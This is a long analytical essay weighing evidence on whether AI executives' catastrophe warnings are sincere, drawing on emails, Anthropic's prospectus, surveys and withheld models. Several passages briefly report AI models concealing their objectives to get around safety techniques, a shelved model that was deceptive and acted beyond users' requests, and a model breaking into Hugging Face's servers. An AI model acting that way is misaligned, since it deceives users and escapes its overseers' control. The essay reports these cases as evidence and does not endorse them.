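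Amodei took the danger seriously enough to spend hours discussing it, but he mostly argued that it was smaller than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and then, once it has the power, covers the universe in smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible, according to MIRI's summary (2014). In the accompanying transcript, Amodei objected that such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world". He suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would make some disabling mistake first. He also thought engineers could catch a dangerous plan by having the AI print out its internal state.

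Amodei accepted that an AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal such as making paperclips, and he thought it would be dangerous for an AI to include people's reactions to it in its plans. When Yudkowsky mentioned the theory that everyone would take the danger seriously after a "watershed moment" when AI looked imminent, Amodei said he had offered that theory himself.

The transcript therefore refutes the idea that Amodei discovered the danger only when he had a product to sell. But Alexander overstates what it proves, because Amodei's position in 2013 was closer to criticism of Yudkowsky than to his own warning of 2026. He had no money at stake on either side of the argument then.

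By July 2017 Amodei sounded much more like he does now. In the podcast interview mentioned earlier, he said that his team at OpenAI mainly worked on technical safety but also thought about how to get AI organisations to cooperate. He said others would join the field once they saw how powerful AI was, and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" OpenAI was still a non-profit with no product, and he was an employee. He had a reason to make the work sound important, because he was building up a safety team and the episode was about how to become an AI researcher. But it seems unlikely that he would attract recruits by inventing the risk of a race in which his own employer would compete.

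In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At the time he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and had no AI company. The post would be stronger evidence of sincerity if he had not proposed an AI laboratory to Musk three months later. He may already have had one in mind when he wrote it.

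### The OpenAI founders' emails

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives* (Habryka, 2024) collects these emails and others that OpenAI released in its own defence.

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he said, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that a non-profit would own, with start-up-like pay for the people working on it if it succeeded.

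That email, written more than six months before OpenAI existed, contains both the race argument and the replacement excuse. It counts against the suspicion that the companies made up the race later to justify what they were already doing. But Altman had concluded that stopping AI development was impossible without having tried to stop it, and he went straight on to how he might build it.

In June he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". He also advised holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could present it as the thinking of someone now doing the work. The hype explanation predicts this attention to timing, but so does a wish to be heard, since lawmakers might listen more closely to someone who was building AI.

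OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 is evidence against the explanation that AI leaders warn of catastrophe to create hype. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent and that the press would mostly quote its opening. Each then drafted opening paragraphs that promised to benefit humanity and prevent a concentration of power. Neither draft mentioned extinction or loss of control, although Altman had called AI the greatest threat to humanity ten months earlier. This evidence is limited to 2015 and to an audience of researchers, many of whom disliked talk of such threats. Investors in 2026 may respond differently.

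Most of the fear in the emails is about who would control the technology. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that one of OpenAI's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and feared that Musk could too under the terms he wanted.

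In the race model, sincere people neglect safety only if they are hostile to their rivals in this way, as the founders privately were. A commenter on the archive offers the less flattering explanation that Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else. The emails cannot rule that out, since someone who fears that the wrong side will win and someone who simply wants to win would both start a competing laboratory.

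The founders also discussed the danger from AI itself. In January 2016 Musk forwarded a message warning that OpenAI's plan to publish its research might increase the risk. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware might otherwise build an unsafe system. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

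The founders focused more on money and rank in 2017, when they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. In the September email, titled "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

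They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI. People who were only pretending to worry about that question would have had no reason to confess to neglecting it, so the confession is good evidence that the worry was real. It is equally good evidence that the prospect of money could lead them to set that worry aside.

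In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". A sincere person can know that a good reputation is useful. Brockman also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That was much more optimistic than the warning he and Altman gave in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control.

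### The argument over an arms race

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported on a dispute inside OpenAI in the same period, in a passage that Alexander quotes. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley presented to the executives on how OpenAI might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembered it, Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking "So how do we raise more money?" and "How do we win?"

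Two years earlier, Brockman had written to Musk that he hoped to move the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". His reported question looks bad beside that, but it does not show that he thought AI was safe. In July 2017 Sutskever had written to Brockman and Musk that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Anyone who believed that would think winning was the way to make AI safe. The story also relies on Hedley's memory of meetings nine years before, and Amodei had hired Hedley during what Alexander describes as a long feud between a safety faction and a business faction.

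The account is stronger evidence about Amodei. He brought in someone to work on cooperation between laboratories, in private meetings, four years before Anthropic existed. The plan resembles the one he published in September 2026, with common limits among companies first and an international agreement later. Protecting Anthropic's lead or advertising its models can't explain why he supported coordination in 2017, though he could have found new uses for the idea since.

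### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), before it first sells shares to the public. The risk factors section takes up 93 of the 335 pages. The best-known sentence concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

An article by The State of AI argues that the warning in Anthropic's prospectus differs in kind from the earlier ones. Talking about extinction had few downsides for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a risk factor is a legal representation of what management believes could go wrong. Those legal consequences would make the prospectus more credible evidence of management's beliefs, but the way the law works suggests that the evidence is weak.

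SEC rules require a company registering shares for sale to describe the material factors that make them risky, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out one that it had to include. They don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The chief executive (who signs the statement), the directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care to check it.

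Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving out a warning, but an unnecessary warning gives anyone little reason to sue. Specific warnings also help the company in court, because judges often dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if the company printed a clear caution with it. Warning labels on cigarette packets have given cigarette makers similar protection.

In a hypothetical case, a company's lawyers see a 1-in-10,000 chance that leaving out a warning will lead to a $10 billion judgment. Including the warning saves the company $1 million on average and costs it almost nothing, unless it frightens investors. A company would therefore list a danger even if its executives thought it almost impossible. Human extinction would produce no lawsuits, but a warning about it gives some protection after a smaller catastrophe.

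Anthropic's lawyers would have found it hard to leave the subject out. In September Hubinger had said publicly that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the risk. If 99% of companies in that position would include the risk when their executives believed in it, and 90% would when they did not, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, so including it is very weak evidence of belief.

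The wording weakens the evidence further. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and elsewhere, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks if people built and ran it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic gives no probability there and does not say that its management agrees, so the sentence would be true even if every executive dismissed the concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

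This restraint counts a little against the hype explanation. If Anthropic's executives thought that talk of extinction raised the value of the shares, the prospectus was an obvious place for it. But lawyers cut bold claims of every kind, and the founders did mention danger in their letter to prospective shareholders. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay also observes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

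Statements about what has already happened are more informative than statements about what might happen. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. Anthropic accordingly wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also admitted its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If these statements were false, Anthropic would have told investors that its product was worse than it is, for no legal benefit. The statements are good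 evidence that management thinks its safeguards are imperfect, but that is a much weaker claim than that AI might end humanity.

Anthropic also told investors that its caution could cost them money. It had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by designating it a national security risk. The filing lists lost or delayed sales as possible results of the dispute, along with "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide.

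As Mowshowitz reads the business plan in Anthropic's filing, it is mainly to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei had given AI building better AI as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic promises to accept outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will otherwise pace its work only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic had strong legal reasons to describe its plans accurately, so the filing is good evidence that it meant to keep racing unless others stopped. The sincere explanation predicts this, but a company with no fear of AI would have written the same plan.

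Comparisons with other filings do not help much. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta when it first sold shares. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says sprawling lists of risks are common in these documents. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, although Musk has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20%. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, told investors in its annual report for 2018 only that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges. SpaceX and Alphabet both have large businesses besides AI, so a short treatment of AI is weak evidence of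 what Musk or Hassabis believes.

### Who chose the documents, and what they leave out

Musk's lawyers and OpenAI chose most of the emails that the public can read. Musk was trying to show that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, and OpenAI was trying to show that Musk had wanted to control it. Both sides therefore had reason to publish messages about money and power, but little reason to publish ordinary discussions of safety. The published emails probably make the founders look more ambitious, and less worried about AI itself, than their full correspondence would.

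OpenAI complains that Musk "cherry-picks" snippets from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained through the suit, and that the surrounding context changes their meaning. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* itself presents only selected excerpts. Copies of the same document can also differ in wording. In the court's copy of "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman were considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", while OpenAI's copy has "even the non-solicit agreement". The difference changes little, but a reader with only one copy would miss it.

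An old document also cannot show that its author still believes what it says. Amodei has become more alarmed since 2013, and his stake in AI has grown too. The obvious reason for his alarm is that systems he then discussed as hypothetical now exist, but his career in the industry has also given him reasons he didn't have at Stanford to talk about the danger. Brockman appears to have gone from being confident about safety in 2018 to giving a grave public warning in 2026. His private view may have changed in the same way, but the latest messages in the archive date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

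## Researchers without a stake, people who left, and executives who do not warn

If AI leaders warn of catastrophe because warnings are good for business, people who gain nothing from the warnings should be less alarmed, and most executives who would gain should warn too. University researchers, employees who gave up shares and the heads of other large technology companies provide a rough test.

### Surveys of AI researchers

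Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published the 2024 results in September 2026, based on responses from 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, Alexander reports, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

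The 2023 survey used nearly the same method, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains in detail. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. Nearly all of them received one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random:

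| What probability do you put on… | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this outcome? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causing it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause the outcome, so its median should not be higher than the median for all the ways combined, yet it was twice as high. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% also ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the question. The "over half" figure from 2024 could therefore reflect growing concern or just the question's wording.

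The format of a question can matter much more. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw the usual format. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of 1% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. She also accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and that some respondents had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. The figures show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they are a poor measure of the danger itself.

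Worried people might also be more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 report, shows how large such an effect can be. People who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their average estimate before the discussion began was 50.5%. Grace's invitation avoided the most obvious cause of this problem. The 2023 respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had the same 5% median as everyone else. That makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, although people who have hardly considered a question are not likely to forecast it well.

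For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London invited 99,516 authors to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. It also criticised the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters with special access to the future.

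O'Donovan and colleagues put the response rate in London at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the responses that the survey team kept. AI Impacts' 15% response rate for its own survey counts anyone who answered at all, so 7.6% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

The results are compatible, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity some day and still worry most about fraud this year. The London team also counted some related fears separately, including alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these raises the share to at most 10.4%, since some answers fell into more than one category. Many researchers share the leaders' belief that AI could be catastrophic, but few name it as their main concern.

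Neither survey suggests that people in industry are more alarmed than academics. In 2023 both groups had medians of at least 5%, according to AI Impacts. In London, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. This counts against the idea that working for a company makes people talk up the danger. But anonymous answers can't serve as publicity, so a defender of the hype explanation could reply that industry researchers are less worried in private than they sound in public. The sample also included many firms other than the frontier developers.

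In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the AI researchers in another, more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may have shifted as AI improved, but the questions were different, and a researcher might want a slowdown to protect jobs.

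### People who left and what it cost them

Alexander lists Geoffrey Hinton among experts with no tie to a major AI company, but that became true only when Hinton left Google in 2023. He was 75 and already famous, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Yoshua Bengio, who also turned to campaigning that year, was a university professor with no comparable job to give up. His warnings are useful instead because he did not depend on an AI company's success.

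Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He later founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His refusal is an unusually clear costly signal because he could have resigned, signed and kept his shares. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have refused only if they valued the publicity, or the freedom to criticise OpenAI for other reasons, more than the money they might lose.

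Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. He left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, and Alexander guesses that he gave up millions of dollars. Karpf replied at the time that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. A new salary would not necessarily make up for shares in a company preparing to go public, but a public resignation may help a career in AI safety, which would offset some of the loss.

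Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a non-profit research group. He later put the chance of doom at "50/50" soon after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

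These people had little reason to keep repeating a sales pitch after they left, so their continued alarm is good evidence that they were sincere. Former employees can also describe what their bosses say in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to colleagues. Under the hype explanation, executives would be calmer in private than in public. Coxon did not name the executives, so his account is weak evidence about any one of them.

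Counting the people who left in alarm would not show how common the alarm is. Employees who resign out of fear have a reason to say so publicly, and reporters have a reason to call them, while those who leave for a better salary usually go unnoticed. Many employees who share the fear also stay, as Evan Hubinger did.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

Many of the executives who profit most from AI have played down the risk of extinction. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, collected statements from the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Musk explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

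Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," he told The New Yorker, comparing it to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. By April 2024 he was more careful, saying only that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to such a risk. Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not mention extinction in his enthusiastic 2024 letter to shareholders. Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question.

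Others were less consistent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", but four months earlier he had told an interviewer that runaway AI would be "a real problem". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Sundar Pichai of Google said that year that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

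These statements date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved enormously since then, so they are evidence of how the executives spoke at the time but not of what they believe in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, so some people at Zuckerberg's company were by then worried enough to ask for help.

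Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was still unworried in October 2026, according to Alexander. LeCun has long accused AI industrialists of spreading fear to capture regulators. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so he also has a stake and would lose from rules that slowed AI down. He held the same view before he had the company, so his stake does not make him insincere. The three prizewinners disagree about the danger, which shows that expertise does not settle the question.

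Lovely asks why more technology executives would not warn of extinction if such warnings helped the industry. This is a serious problem for the hype explanation. Few people gain more than Huang when investors believe that AI will be immensely powerful, yet he promoted its power without warning of danger. Nadella did the same when he said AI might be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Zuckerberg went further in 2014, when he invited Musk to a meeting and asked him to tone down his warnings, which Zuckerberg privately considered bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

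The regulatory capture explanation fits this comparison better, because it does not predict that every company will warn. Rules limiting the training of large models could protect the leading developers but would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, so the executives' interests could explain both the warnings and the dismissals. A commenter on Lovely's essay adds that Microsoft could benefit from both sides of the argument. Its GitHub service depends on freely shared software, while its partner OpenAI would gain from limits on rivals who release powerful models openly.

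An executive's silence does not prove disbelief either. Several people have reported that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could replace humanity and regards efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". If they are right, he believes in the danger but neither warns about it nor minds it.

Altman and Amodei also changed their emphasis as their companies grew. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and the only drawback he specified in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. The following month Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which is the reverse of what the hype explanation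 predicts. By late 2026 both men sounded grave again, as their companies prepared to sell shares. Either more capable AI or a new audience could explain that change.

### Whether the warners are independent of one another

Concern among people with nothing to sell shows that an informed person can sincerely believe the warnings, but not that Altman or Amodei does. If half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, a reader who knew nothing else about an executive might start with even odds that the executive agrees, though people who found AI companies are not a random sample of researchers. An executive who did not believe the warnings would also find it easier to repeat a fear that respected scientists already hold than to invent one.

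*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an academic's 2026 account of a meeting on AI safety, observes that some AI researchers expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". These researchers aren't competing to build AI and have no shares to protect. Their example makes a gap between belief and conduct weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears, although living as before is different from building the thing one fears.

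Karpf objects that the people who warn are not independent witnesses. He says practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing. He argues that their careers, fortunes and romances are tied to that community. Someone with no shares in an AI company could therefore still lose friends and status by changing their mind. Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up or risked money, but they may have gained standing among people whose opinion mattered to them.

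Christiano and Amodei wrote a well-known paper on AI safety together, so their warnings should not count as independent. AI Impacts sent some of its 2022 survey invitations under the name of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement, paid for the 2023 survey. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics say this focus distracts from the harm AI already does to privacy and workers. Grace answers that her team had little reason to please the funder because funding for the survey was easy to find, and that response rates hardly changed when the team used different institutions' logos.

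Karpf's objection is much weaker against Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in academic machine learning decades before AI safety was a career. It also does not explain the answers of 2023 survey respondents who had barely thought about the subject, unless the community's ideas had already spread through the whole field. The people who warn also do not act as one bloc. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on AI risk for years, published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (the development of AI that can improve itself).

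Karpf offers his objection as a reason to doubt that the warnings are true, not that they are sincere. A community that had persuaded itself of the danger would produce sincere employees and, quite possibly, sincere chief executives. If he is right about the Rationalists, that weakens both the case that AI will end the world and the case that its builders are only pretending to fear it.

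## What the companies did when caution was costly

Kokotajlo put his own shares at risk when he left OpenAI. Company leaders say their companies have made sacrifices too. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Whether a sacrifice is evidence of belief depends on what the company lost and what it got in return.

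### Models held back

On four well-known occasions, a company withheld a model on safety grounds:

| Model | How long the company held it back | What it gave up | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Almost no revenue, since it had no products | Worldwide press attention |
| Anthropic's first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Time for safety research and, later, a reputation for restraint |
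| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 until a similar model went on general sale in June | Nine weeks of general sales and up to $100 million in free usage | Publicity, ties with large companies and an argument for regulation |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in September 2026, with a successor in November | A month or two of sales of an improved model | Goodwill, and no blame for a model that misbehaved |

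Holding back a model loses sales, but it also advertises the model. If a company calls its product too dangerous to release, people will assume it is powerful, and they can't try it to check. In the inequality from the first section, the lost sales are *c* and the publicity is part of *r*. Withholding a more powerful model loses more sales but also attracts more publicity, so both *c* and *r* are higher.

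In an invented example, a company earns $80 million a month from its current model and would earn $100 million a month from a new one. A two-month delay costs it $40 million, because customers keep paying for the old model. If publicity from the delay is worth $50 million, even an executive who sees no danger will choose to delay. But if a rival is likely to use those two months to take customers worth another $300 million, the delay costs $340 million, or $290 million after subtracting the value of the publicity, and only an executive who values the reduction in risk at more than that will choose it.

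GPT-2 was a program that continued a passage of text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It meant uses such as fake news and spam, not human extinction. It then released larger versions in stages. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had nothing to sell, so *c* was close to zero, and someone who only wanted headlines would have done the same. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence of what anyone involved believed, including Amodei, who co-led the team.

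The first Claude is much better evidence. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account a year later, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company had not advertised the model while holding it back, so publicity can't explain the decision. A founder who worried about speeding up the race would have made the same choice. But hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to become that popular, so Anthropic probably expected to lose far less by waiting than it did. It had also just raised $580 million and did not urgently need sales.

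Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

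That June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. To measure skill at building exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

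Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. However, the British government's AI Security Institute reported "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

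Anthropic therefore had a real reason to restrict the model, which counts against the simplest version of the hype explanation, that the company made up the danger. It could still have welcomed the attention, since a claim that a model is powerful helps sell it at least as well when the claim is true. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and introduced large companies to the model. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used Mythos Preview as its main example of why AI needed binding regulation. That month Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with added safeguards. Because the restriction was so short and brought so many benefits, either a sincere leader or a cynical one could have chosen it.

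OpenAI's reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was less flattering than a claim that the model was too powerful, and so less useful as publicity. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI then confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

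But a dishonest assistant is also a bad product, and another incident would have been especially damaging to OpenAI two months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also had plenty to sell in the meantime, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI now enforces some minimum standard, but weak evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

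### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI probably sacrificed more that summer by pausing some of its training. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. (In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on its scale. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

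OpenAI did this without waiting for its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's decision shows that competition does not prevent a company from slowing down alone for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence of whether a company could do so for a year.

The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence of concern than the pause to repair security. Any company would make such repairs after its software broke into someone else's servers, whatever its executives thought about extinction. The longer hold affected future versions of Astra that no customer had seen, and OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing.

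OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The company's head of safety systems and its head of ethics had recently left. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can barely serve its existing customers loses less by delaying its next model. But the shortage followed Astra's launch, so it explains Altman's talk of a joint slowdown in September better than it explains the August pause.

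OpenAI then used the delay in its publicity. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, its previous model attempted forbidden attacks 56% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also announced that Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of hacking skill. Two days later it launched the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If the test results are right, the precautions did some good. Because of the publicity, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI lost overall from the delay.

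### OpenAI's promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. The promise covered only compute the company had already secured, so if its computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

OpenAI appears to have broken even this limited promise. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised fifth of compute.

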